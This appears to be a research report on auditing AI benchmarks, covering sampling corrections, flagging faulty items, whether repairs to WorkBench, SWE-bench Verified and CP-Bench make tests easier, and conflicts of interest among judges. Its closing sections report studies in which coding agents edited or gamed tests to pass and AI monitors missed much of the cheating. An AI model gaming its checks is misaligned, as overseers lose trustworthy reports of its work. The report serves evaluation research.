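Here u and v are the faults the auditor found, r₁ is the share of failures reviewed, and r₂ is the share of passes reviewed. Without this reweighting, the auditor would subtract only five passes and report 93.5%, a score almost as inflated as if nobody had reviewed any passes.

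The corrected score now has a margin of error, because another sample might have contained three or eight undeserved passes. If 30 of the 900 passes are undeserved, the margins are roughly as follows.

| Passes reviewed | Undeserved passes found, on average | 95% margin on the corrected score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 | ±4.4 |
| 150 | 5 | ±2.4 |
| 300 | 10 | ±1.5 |
| 900 | 30 | 0 |

In this example, a sample of 50 is too small to settle much. With 150, the auditor still can't distinguish 91.0% from the original 90.0%, but can show that 94.0% is probably too high. The margins cover only the grading of these 1,000 items and don't include the usual additional uncertainty about which items are in the suite.

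A sample with no undeserved passes is useful too. If the auditor reads 150 passes and finds all of them sound, the true rate of undeserved passes is unlikely to be above 2%, or 18 of the 900. That is just under the limit of 20 that applies when there are 40 false failures, so the auditor can be fairly confident that correcting the failures has made the score more accurate.

For medical tests, Meier suggested this kind of sampling in 1998, and Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to calculate the estimates and their standard errors. In their example, the method needed the perfect test on 800 samples, 200 from each group. Comparing the new test directly with the perfect one would have taken about 1,450 for the same precision. An AI evaluator can save effort in the same way by reviewing a large share of the failures, where faults are common, and a smaller share of the passes.

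Reviewing passes requires an accurate reviewer, because most passes are deserved and even a low error rate can reject many of them. In the example, a reviewer who wrongly rejected 5% of the 870 deserved passes would remove about 44, more than the 30 undeserved ones. The corrected score would then fall below 87%.

Guo observed this effect with two AI judges. When both agreed that an image was mislabelled, they were right 86% of the time on images that classifiers had failed on, but only 68% of the time on random images. Half of the images that classifiers had failed on were mislabelled, compared with 11% of the random images.

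A second reviewer can catch such false alarms, but checking only the rejected passes is one-sided again because it can only restore points. The second reviewer should therefore also see some of the passes that the first one accepted. Mixing passes and failures and hiding the original grades would also help, because reviewers who know they are reading failures may expect to find faults.

### Flagging items by response patterns

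Random sampling is a slow way to find individual faults when they are rare. "Fantastic Bugs", from the Stanford AI Lab, looks for them in the pattern of passes and failures across many models. It uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

On a sound question, models with high total scores should pass more often than models with low ones. A wrong answer key can reverse this. In the mailbox example, only a model that repeats the generator's mistake passes. The researchers calculate three statistics for each question, one comparing the models' results on it with their total scores and two comparing those results with results on other questions. If the benchmark measures a single ability and a few other assumptions hold, none of the three should be negative, so a negative value is a reason to inspect the question.

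The team tried the method on nine benchmarks and had experts check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. An AI judge can make a first pass before the experts start, and this works especially well for grading faults. When a model reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty. People had found about 30 faulty questions among the 100, and 28 of those had grading faults. A typical grading fault is to reject "$4.00" because the answer key has "4".

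Such faults can greatly change a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top afterwards.

An auditor who uses this method doesn't have to start from one model's failures, so the corrections can lower scores as well as raise them. But the flagged questions are the most suspicious ones, so neither the 84% nor the 59.4% from SWE-bench Verified can serve as an error rate for a whole benchmark. People had already identified 88 invalid questions out of 997 on GSM8K, and each statistic found many of them at first and then few more. The three statistics flagged different questions, and none found all 88. A sound question can also look suspicious, for example if it requires a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't test.

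The method is weakest on saturated benchmarks, because a question that every model passes has no pattern to analyse. If the grader accepts any answer to such a question, the auditor will find out only by reading some of the passing answers.

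## Which changes are corrections, and which make the test easier?

Once an auditor confirms that an item is faulty, the maintainers have to decide how to repair it. Some repairs also remove part of the task, such as adding the starting date to the question in the mailbox example.

A change is a correction if it makes the items or grading match what the benchmark already claimed to measure, but it makes the test easier if it lowers the difficulty of what is measured, intentionally or not. Evaluators have no agreed standard for telling the two apart. This report draws the four questions below from the cases so far, and readers can apply them to any published list of changes.

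1. Aim: was the item wrong by the benchmark's own stated aim?
2. Reversal: would the maintainers have made the same change if it had lowered scores?
3. Rule: did they fix the rule for changing items before they saw its effect on scores, and did they apply it to passes as well as failures?
4. Difficulty: does a competent person still find the sound items as hard as before?

### What each question misses

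Whether a change fits the benchmark's aim is the easiest question to answer, because the original paper usually states what the benchmark should measure. But a repair can fix a real fault and still make the test easier. A bigger boat makes Apple's impossible River Crossing puzzles solvable, but it also removes the need to search. Some aims are also too broad to rule out many changes. Almost any change to an office benchmark, for example, makes it more realistic in some respect.

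The reversal question is hypothetical, so readers have to answer it from indirect evidence. When Jin and Zhu corrected BIRD, they added an invented 11-minute lap time that could only lower agents' scores, which suggests that they weren't trying to raise them. However, maintainers can make a test easier even if they don't care about scores. For example, they might save money by deleting every item that takes more than ten minutes to run. They would do this whichever way the scores moved, but the slow items may well be the hardest.

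The question can also be too strict. If a model gets 8 out of 96 tax questions right, people will look for a bug that they might not have looked for if it had got 80 right. The decimal-point repair in LegalBench is correct whatever made someone look for the bug.

A rule that maintainers fix in advance and apply to every item protects against the bias of auditing only the items that models failed, but the rule itself may be bad. For example, a rule that removes every item a solver can't settle within a minute can make the test easier. Maintainers should still correct a provably wrong answer key, even if someone noticed it only after seeing the scores.

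Evaluators can check whether a change made the questions easier by giving people some sound items in both the old and new forms. This would miss changes in grading. If a grader starts to accept any number within 50% of the key, the questions are just as hard to answer correctly, but the test is much easier to pass. The experiment would also miss changes that affect only models. For example, a model may later train on an answer key published online, even though publishing it doesn't help people who haven't looked at it.

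### The WorkBench changes

Styles and Miller published a list of changes to WorkBench with *WorkBench Revisited* in June 2026. The changes are a useful case because the benchmark's original aim was explicit. Styles and colleagues wrote in 2024 that each task has one unambiguous correct outcome, and that the tasks are hard because they require planning, choosing tools and often several actions. The table covers only aim and difficulty because the other two questions are about how the maintainers handled the revision as a whole.

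| Change | Wrong by the 2024 aim? | Sound tasks as hard as before? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed answers that were one day off | Yes | Yes | Correction |
| Fixed prompts that did not match their answers | Yes | Yes, if the new prompt requires the same work | Correction |
| Stated the sandbox's rules in the tool descriptions | Partly | No, where agents could have discovered the rule | Arguable |
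| Raised the search limit from 5 results to 200 | Doubtful | No | Arguable, closer to easing |

The fixes to the date answers and mismatched prompts are clearly corrections, because a task can't have an unambiguous outcome if its answer key contradicts its prompt. Agents still have to do the same counting after the dates are recomputed, and an agent that made the same mistake as the generator can lose points.

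The tool descriptions are harder to classify. An agent's only information about the sandbox, WorkBench's simulated office, comes from the descriptions of its 26 tools and the replies it gets when it uses them. The agent can learn some rules from the replies. In one of the 2024 examples, an agent tries to create a task on the "Front End" board, gets a reply that no such board exists but "Front end" does, and corrects itself.

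An agent can miss other rules because nothing goes visibly wrong. The 2024 description of the calendar search gives a maximum of five events, but the description of the email search gives none. When a search drops results without a warning, an agent that deletes everything it finds may treat the task as finished.

The new descriptions can count as a correction. Styles and colleagues wrote that each description contains any limits on the tool, so a description that left out a limit was wrong by their own account. Also, when an agent fails because nobody told it about a limit, the failure is little evidence of how well it plans or chooses tools.

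These changes can also be seen as making the test easier, because real software is full of undocumented behaviour. A careful person who keeps getting exactly five results will suspect a limit and search again. Agents once had to notice such behaviour themselves, but the new descriptions now document it. The 2024 paper lists failure to understand the limits of tools among the agent's main sources of error, so it attributes at least some of these failures to the agent.

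Both readings are reasonable, and which one is right probably depends on the rule. Stating a rule is a correction if agents had no practical way to discover it. If an error message would have revealed the rule, stating it mostly saves the agent a step.

There is a stronger case that changing the search limit made the test easier. The 2024 paper explains that an agent that needs many events must search several times with different time windows and combine the results. It also describes agents failing on tasks such as "Cancel all future meetings with Sam" because they cancelled only some of the meetings and stopped. Repeating the search and deletion would have worked, so these tasks were solvable. Each had one correct outcome, and the description of the calendar search stated the limit.

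The longest WorkBench tasks require 12 actions. If an agent has to delete 12 meetings, a limit of five results per search forces it to search at least three times, while a limit of 200 lets it find them all in one search. The original sandbox holds only 300 calendar events and 500 emails, so few sensible searches would reach the new limit, and in practice raising it to 200 is almost the same as removing it.

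This change is arguably a correction, because WorkBench is supposed to represent realistic office work, and ordinary calendar and mail programs don't stop at five results. The low limit may also have suited the models of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B scored 0% when given all the tools, because the tool descriptions alone were too long for them to process. On this view, recent agents were losing points because of an outdated limit in the sandbox.

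An agent that now cancels Sam's meetings after a single search has passed an easier task than the one agents failed in 2024, though maintainers are free to decide that repeated searching is no longer worth testing. Whether this change counts as a correction partly determines how many of GPT-4's eight extra points on the corrected benchmark reflect a fairer test.

The size of an increase doesn't help to classify it. In the 2024 paper, Styles and colleagues raised GPT-4's score from 43% to 49% in two different ways:

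- They gave the agent only the tools for the kind of work each task involved. This takes away part of the choice of tools, which was one of the stated challenges, so it is an easing.
- They let the agent retry a task up to five times if it had failed to write the keyword ACTION, which it needed to trigger a tool. One could call this fairer, since the keyword has nothing to do with office work, or simply more generous.

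They kept 43% as the headline score and reported both of the higher figures separately, so readers could decide for themselves.

### Harder is not always more correct

A change that lowers scores isn't necessarily a correction. In the original WorkBench, 122 of the 690 tasks require no action. One is to schedule a meeting with Akira if there hasn't been one in the last seven days. There has been one, so an agent that does nothing passes.

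Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, passed 77% of the tasks in which the right outcome was no change and 2% of the others. That is about 94 passes against 11, so roughly nine-tenths of its passes came from the no-change tasks. Some of those passes were probably luck, since weaker models often failed to use the tools in the required format, which would leave everything unchanged.

The maintainers could require evidence that the agent had looked at the calendar. Scores would fall, and the change would do well on the reversal question. But WorkBench deliberately grades only the outcome, and by that standard an agent that leaves the calendar alone when nothing needs doing deserves to pass. The new requirement might make a better benchmark, but the benchmark would no longer measure only the outcome.

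### Removing items

Maintainers can also delete or replace a faulty item. This requires more caution than repairing it, because removing a hard item has the same effect on the score as removing an impossible one. If a model passes 300 of 500 items, removing 50 that it failed raises its score from 60% to 66.7%, whether those items were impossible or just hard.

Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) faced this choice with *Avalon*, a survival game for AI agents. Its generators build three-dimensional worlds in which the agent has to find food, for example by climbing a cliff or building a bridge. The benchmark has 20 tasks with 50 worlds each. To set a human standard, 32 volunteers played for about 215 hours in virtual reality, and at least five people tried each world.

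Albrecht and colleagues replaced the worlds that had been reported as practically impossible. They found that only one, or 0.1% of those originally generated, was actually impossible. They state this in the paper and cover the replaced worlds in an appendix.

If we score each world as pass or fail, replacing the impossible world raised the highest possible score from 99.9% to 100%. The other replacements removed worlds that an agent could in principle have finished, so they left that maximum unchanged and made the benchmark slightly easier.

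There was still a reason to replace them. Avalon's scores are relative to people, with 0 for an agent that acts at random and 1 for the average human player:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

If people do no better than a random agent in some world, the score for that world has a denominator of zero and is meaningless. But a benchmark that leaves out such worlds can't measure whether an agent succeeds where people fail.

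The replacements can hardly have affected scores in 2022. The best agent averaged 0.23 across all tasks, so replacing ten worlds on which it scored zero with ten average ones would have raised its average by only about 0.002. The effect would be larger for an agent that completes nearly all the other worlds.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2024

Much more was removed from SWE-bench. The original benchmark took its tests from each software project's own fix for the bug. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user had reported that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored one of its settings. The test required the fixed code to issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

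OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on two scales, one for how poorly the description specified the task and one for how likely the tests were to reject valid repairs. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings on each scale and removed any problem with a 2 or 3 on either. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and OpenAI chose the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. With Agentless, the best open-source harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

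The filter did not depend on any model's results and was applied to every problem in the sample, so it does well on the rule question. But both rating scales covered faults that make correct work fail. A developer who noticed that the tests were too easy to satisfy could report this only in a free-form comment. Such a filter will mostly raise scores, even if the people who apply it are impartial. OpenAI had a good reason to look hardest for this kind of fault, because it used the benchmark to track how well models can act without supervision, and an underestimate could hide a danger.

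The filter also removed many solvable problems. If the sample represents the whole benchmark, the 16% is an average over the 31.7% of problems that survived and the 68.3% that did not. GPT-4o's pass rate x on the removed problems then follows from

0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683·x = 16%

which gives x ≈ 8%. That is a quarter of its rate on the surviving problems, but if the removed problems had all been impossible it would be zero. (Some of those passes may have been undeserved.) OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous and accepted this to be more confident in what remained.

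The filter is likely to remove sound problems because it counts the worst of three ratings. If each developer independently objected to 10% of sound problems, the filter would remove 27% of them. If each objected to 20% of the complicated sound problems, it would remove 49% of those. Slightly more caution about hard problems would therefore leave the benchmark with a larger share of easy ones.

The filter removed a larger share of the long problems than of the short ones. The developers had estimated that 22.2% of the sample, or about 377 problems, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour to fix. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could when choosing the final 500, but only 45, or 12%, passed the screening. About 37% of the shorter problems passed. The long problems may have more faults because they involve more details that a description can leave out. The developers may also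 have objected more readily to problems they found difficult.

### Comparing scores within difficulty bands

OpenAI recognised that the shift towards short problems could explain some of the increase, and checked by comparing scores within difficulty bands. The overall score is an average of the scores in each band, weighted by the band's share of the problems:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here w is the share of problems in a band and s is the score on those problems. If the new benchmark merely contains more problems from the easy bands, the shares change but the score within each band stays the same. If the filter removed impossible problems from every band, the scores within the bands rise.

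OpenAI averaged the results of several open-source harnesses running GPT-4o and found that scores rose within difficulty bands. The increase was clearest in the two easiest bands, which had the most problems. SWE-bench Lite, an earlier and easier selection from the same benchmark, had higher overall scores but no apparent change within bands.

According to the published shares, problems of under an hour made up 77.8% of the original benchmark and 91% of SWE-bench Verified. This change in mix would raise the score most if GPT-4o had failed every longer problem. It would then have passed 16/0.778 = 20.6% of the shorter ones, and the new mix alone would have raised its score from 16% to 0.91 × 20.6 = 18.7%. So at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points come from having fewer problems of over an hour. A shift from half-hour problems to ten-minute ones could have added something, but most of the increase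 needs another explanation.

The comparison doesn't show that fairness is the other explanation, because problems within a band also differ in difficulty. Suppose 40 of a band's 100 problems are impossible, 30 are moderate (the model passes half) and 30 are hard (it passes a tenth).

| Problems removed from the band | Problems left | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 40 impossible | 60 | 18 | 30% |
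| 20 impossible and 20 hard | 60 | 16 | 27% |

The score within the band rises in both cases, and nobody could tell from the increase how many solvable problems the filter had removed.

The bands also differ from a measure of how hard a problem is for a model, because they estimate how long a capable engineer would need if the problem had no faults. A vague bug report might describe a ten-minute repair but be difficult mostly because the programmer has to work out what the user wants. Removing all such reports would raise scores within the short bands, but the benchmark would no longer test this skill, which professional programmers need. The developers, however, were supposed to reject only reports too vague to be fair.

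OpenAI helped develop a more reliable evaluation harness for the same release, because faulty software environments had caused correct repairs to fail. If the 16% came from the older evaluation harness, part of the rise within bands could be due to the new one rather than to the selection of problems. OpenAI ran each agent harness only once. The benchmark has only 45 problems of more than an hour, so the comparison provides little evidence about its hardest part.

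So the comparison is good evidence that the test didn't get easier through a change in the mix of short and long repairs, but weak evidence that it didn't get easier through the removal of difficult problems within each band. A better check would be to ask engineers to attempt some of the removed problems and count how many of their correct repairs fail the tests.

Even this severe filter missed some faulty problems. Epoch AI was later confident that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed, partly because three people had checked every problem, but an audit OpenAI published in 2026 found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the problems.

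### Clarifying a question without giving hints

Repairing an unclear question keeps the item in the benchmark, but the new wording can give away part of the solution. Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, revised CP-Bench, a set of 101 puzzles and planning problems. The model has to turn each description into a formal list of variables and rules, which a constraint solver then uses to find an answer. The revision had three parts:

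- Szeider clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements.
- He added a precise output format to all 101 problems.
- He fixed 19 reference models, the programs that check the answers. Nine had errors in their logic. The other ten contained extra rules that rejected valid solutions.

The ten extra rules were there to break symmetry. For example, a seating plan and its mirror image may both be valid. Programmers often exclude one of them so that the solver has less to search. This is a sensible shortcut for finding an answer, but a grader that uses it will reject about half of the correct answers. Removing such rules is a clear correction, because the problem statement allowed those answers.

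Changes to the wording are harder to classify because they can either clarify which problem to solve or make that problem easier by giving a hint. In practice, a change is a clarification if two competent people could have read the old statement differently and reached different answers, each correct for its reading. If the old statement already determined the answer, the added information is a hint.

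By this standard, one of Szeider's examples is clearly a clarification. The problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and the statement didn't specify whether to round the distances or cut off the decimals. A distance of 4.7 becomes 5 if rounded and 4 if cut off, so the choice can change which route is shortest. Another problem was described as a "magic square" when the task was to find a magic sequence, which is a different puzzle, and correcting the description gives no help with the solution.

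The output formats are mostly harmless too, because they settle details unrelated to solving the problem, such as whether a list starts counting at 0 or 1. But a format can contain a hint. In the n-queens puzzle, the player places n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. A format that asks for one column number per row would suggest a standard choice of variables, with one variable for the position of the queen in each row. CP-Bench tests whether a model can choose the variables itself, so such a format would make the test easier.

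The crossword problem is the most debatable of the published examples. The original gave a picture of the grid and a list of words. Szeider added the length of each slot and the places where words cross, judging that the problem needed them. If the picture was too unclear to read, the addition was necessary. If a careful reader could have worked out the slots from the picture, the new text supplies part of the model, because the crossings are the main constraints in a crossword. Szeider maintains that none of the changes makes the problems easier or hints at how to model them. That is convincing for the reference models and the rounding rule, but less so for the crossword.

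The revision also calls for some caution because Szeider found the faults while testing his own agent. He therefore didn't set the rules for changing items before seeing any results, and he had an interest in a high score. But CP-Bench's creators had independently acknowledged the same kinds of fault, and Szeider added output formats to every problem, including those his agent would have passed anyway. He also published the revised benchmark, so others can check each change.

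Szeider's agent solved all 101 problems on the revised benchmark in each of three runs. The best result in the original CP-Bench paper was about 70%, from an older model using a simpler method on the unrevised problems. Szeider notes that the two figures can't be compared directly, because the older method might also have done better with the clearer problem statements.

If all his changes were legitimate, the 100% is a better measurement of his agent than a score on the old problems, where a correct answer could fail because of a hidden rule or an unstated rounding convention. But any part of the 30-point difference that came from the repairs is not evidence that his agent is better than the older one. Similarly, GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench doubled because the test changed, while the model was no better at fixing bugs.

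## Who should decide that a test item is wrong?

Szeider revised CP-Bench while testing his own agent on it, so he had an interest in the result. A separate problem is that a judge with no such interest may make the same mistakes as the model under test. For example, a rival company has no reason to raise a model's score, but its AI judge may repeat that model's errors if both were trained on much the same text. A mathematician who works for the developer does have an interest in the score, but can still write a proof that anyone can check.

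### How a shared misconception gets into the answer key

In the mailbox example, suppose the key correctly gives 8 as the answer to "How many emails arrived in the last 3 days, counting today?", but the model starts counting a day early and answers 12. An AI judge reviews the failure, makes the same mistake and reports that the key is wrong. If the maintainers accept the report and change the key to 12, the model gains a point for its mistake, and a better model that answers 8 is marked wrong.

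The effect can be large even when the judge is good. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 four-option questions, and its 900 passes are all correct. In 40 of the failures the key is wrong, and in the other 60 the model is wrong. A judge identifies all 40 wrong keys but answers 10% of the whole suite incorrectly. If its errors are unrelated to the model's, it will be wrong on about six of the 60 and pick the same wrong option as the model on about two. If it shares a third of the model's errors, it will pick the same wrong option on 20. The "corrected" score is then 96% when it should be 94%, and 20 sound items now have wrong keys. Both judges are 90% accurate, so readers could not tell them apart from a published accuracy figure.

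*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) tested how well a committee of three AI models judged pairs of yes-or-no image questions that another model had failed. The committee saw neither the stored labels nor the model's answers. In an audited set of 100 failures, 37 had wrong labels and 45 were real errors by the model. The committee accepted only one of the wrong labels, but it also dismissed 12 of the 45 real errors (27%) as faults in the labels. Hiding the label stops a judge from deferring to it, but the judge can still make the same mistake as the model.

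Favouritism, where an AI judge prefers output from itself or its own model family, is a separate problem from shared errors, and the evidence for it is mixed. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models. AI judges' preference for their own output was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. But *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful favouritism among three AI judges marking short answers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that a judge's apparent preference for its own model family disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error.

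Favouritism may therefore matter little when answers are either right or wrong. Errors shared by all three judges could still matter. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* checked for answers that one judge accepted and the other two rejected, which would not reveal such errors.

### What does it prove when all the models agree?

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to find wrong answer keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They selected the 69 questions on which all 12 models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key.

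The answer key was wrong in all 63 cases that Yue and Vance could resolve. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option for the other. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier expert review, had already covered 34 of the 63 cases, so the findings for more than half of them do not rest on Yue and Vance's own judgment.

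Unanimous disagreement with a key is therefore a strong reason to inspect it, but the 12 models' errors are not independent. If they were, and each model were 90% accurate, the chance that all 12 would pick the same wrong option out of four on a given question would be less than 1 in 10¹⁷. Yet they did so at least once, on the question where the experts chose a different answer.

The selection rule also cannot find a wrong key if any of the 12 models gives the same answer. It missed 51 (60%) of the 85 keys that the earlier review had corrected. Models may have given some of those wrong answers because they shared the annotator's misconception or had memorised the key. Other model-based signals miss many faults too. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports that its own signals found between two and four of nine known flaws in MMLU.

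For deciding that a test item is wrong, an argument is better than a vote because readers can check it without trusting the models or the researchers. One disputed item is about how importing an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

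Agreement among models is harder to interpret when few people can check the answer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions without seeing any other model's answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined each objection, which stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key. On 94 of the questions, at least eight of 12 models had agreed on an answer other than the key. The objection stood on 59 of these. If the audit was right to keep the key on the other 35, most of the models had given the same wrong answer.

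In 45 of the 59 cases, the second reviewer's answer matched the models'. Either the models were right or the reviewer had repeated their mistake, and a clinician would have to determine which. The audit also included 60 questions that all 12 models had passed, and it flagged none of them. That suggests few false alarms, but an auditor with the models' misconceptions would also approve any wrong answer keys among those 60. The paper releases the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

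### When models choose the items and people set the labels

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used models to select items for review, but people decided the new labels. Word sense disambiguation means picking the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. For example, the reviewers decided that "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth" meant the written report rather than the activity.

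The team started from 4,917 items that other researchers had already corrected once. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the team sent the 363 items whose labels were rejected by at least six variants to review. Three professional lexicographers judged these items independently, without seeing the old labels or the models' answers. A rule fixed in advance required two of the three to agree. The lexicographers changed 211 labels and confirmed 96, and the team removed the other 56 items.

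The blinding was incomplete, because the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the selecting systems had considered plausible. Still, when the lexicographers reached agreement on a disputed label, they confirmed it nearly a third of the time, so they weren't simply rejecting every label the models had flagged.

Philippov and colleagues regraded old answers, so the changes below come only from the labels. ConSeC and BEM are older systems trained on human-labelled text.

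| System | Score before | Score after | Items gained | Items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 95.6% | 190 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 177 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 84.2% | 84.9% | 113 | 79 |
| BEM | 79.3% | 79.7% | 95 | 79 |

Philippov and colleagues argue that these results are evidence against memorisation. The old labels were public, so a model that had memorised them should have lost points when the labels changed. GPT-5.5 gained many more points than it lost, and the new labels did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

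This argument is weaker than it looks for GPT-5.5, because the model's own answers determined which items people reviewed. If it had memorised a wrong label, most of its eight variants would have given that label, and the item would never have reached the lexicographers. The selection rule excluded nearly all the items on which a correction could have lowered GPT-5.5's score, so the five losses are almost no evidence about memorisation.

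The 190 gains are more informative. GPT-5.5 had rejected the old label on 206 of the 211 changed items, and on 190 of those (92%) it chose the lexicographers' new label rather than another sense they had rejected. Some of this agreement would occur anyway, because a word with only two senses leaves one alternative, and the highlighting may have added to it. The agreement is still good evidence that GPT-5.5 often understood these words better than the earlier annotators had.

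Claude Fable 5 provides a fairer test of memorisation because Anthropic released it after the selection. Its 177 gains against 17 losses support the argument. However, the leading models tend to choose the same senses. On the reviewed items, their agreement was 0.79 with each other and 0.55 with lexicographers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Selecting items that GPT-5.5 disputed therefore brought in many that Claude disputed too.

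The argument doesn't cover the 4,554 unreviewed items. GPT-5.5 matched about 98% of their labels, but a model that had memorised those labels could have done the same. Philippov and colleagues call their argument evidence rather than proof.

Because of this selection, the review came close to a failure-only audit for GPT-5.5, so its corrected score of 95.6% is probably somewhat too high. Before the correction, GPT-5.5 ranked behind Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 92.1%. Afterwards it was ahead of both, with Gemini at 94.9%. The gaps are too small to establish a ranking, but one would expect a shift in this direction when a model helps choose the items for review.

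Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. As a partial check, they counted the unreviewed labels that five model families outside the selection panel all disputed, and found only 16. This count leaves out any wrong label that at least one of those families agreed with. To find those, lexicographers would have to review a random sample of the unflagged items.

### Developers who audit the tests that rank them

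OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses on the benchmark's page. A company that can read the problems can study why its models fail them and report faults that its rivals can't see. Even if every report were accurate, the corrections could favour the company, because nobody would have examined its rivals' failures as closely.

OpenAI also had a stake in SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July it withdrew the recommendation, after an audit that it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

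- AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, ran tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This route marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a judgment from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. This route marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

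OpenAI reports a 74% overlap between the two routes in the kinds of fault they identified. We can calculate from the two totals only that their verdicts on whether a task was broken matched in 57% to 83% of the 286 cases.

The engineers and the agent-assisted review disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Relying on the agents would therefore leave more undeserved passes in place. The two reviews were also less independent than they appear, because neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

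OpenAI stood to gain from the benchmark's decline. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. When the firm replaced SWE-bench Pro in mid-June, Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But the firm had found the benchmark unreliable before OpenAI published its audit, and for a different reason, because some models had copied solutions from a project's history.

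It makes sense to let developers look for faults despite their interest, because they have the transcripts of their models' attempts and can pay for experts. The Stanford AI Lab points out that reviewers need to see the models' replies, as well as the questions and answer keys, to find grading faults. In one SWE-bench Pro task that The Decoder describes, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two. A developer can spot such a fault quickly by reading a failed attempt, but someone who sees only the total score is unlikely to find it.

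Outsiders can do the work too, but it takes more effort. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists reviewed 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark. The official solutions are not public, so the specialists solved the problems themselves, regardless of what the model had answered. They found errors in 21 problems, repaired 19 and dropped two. Anthropic had separately obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements and tested a model on an internal version called CritPt-Corrected. Its experts may well have been right, but outsiders can't check their corrections because that version isn't public.

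### Agents that can change their own tests

A coding agent may be able to edit the tests that grade its work, so it can act on its own opinion that a test is wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests that no correct solution can pass. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told agents to follow the specification, so any pass means the agent violated it.

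GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of simpler tasks from LiveCodeBench with one wrong expected result.

The altered tests were wrong, so an agent would have been right to object to them. Agents should have reported the conflict with the specification, but they put passing the tests first. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

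ImpossibleBench also has generator faults, because an AI model wrote its altered tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks whose tests expect one wrong result and 66 of the 348 whose tests contradict each other, because the alteration had broken the test file. If GPT-5 had failed all 66, its 54% pass rate would be about 67% on the 282 working tasks.

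Results from 2026 don't clearly show that the problem has gone away. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In September, *CheatBench* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and concluded that frontier models still have a high propensity to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), however, reports that earlier problems with Anthropic's models have been resolved in recent versions, based on Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks and models differ, so these findings can all be true.

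A second AI model is not enough to check an agent's edits. In 2025 tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

### Keeping proposals apart from approval

A workable arrangement lets anyone, including the developer, an AI judge or the agent under test, propose a correction with evidence, such as the transcript of a failed attempt or a short calculation. Someone else then decides whether to accept it. Sileo and colleagues partly followed this approach when they had AI models look for faults in generators and then reproduced each fault by hand.

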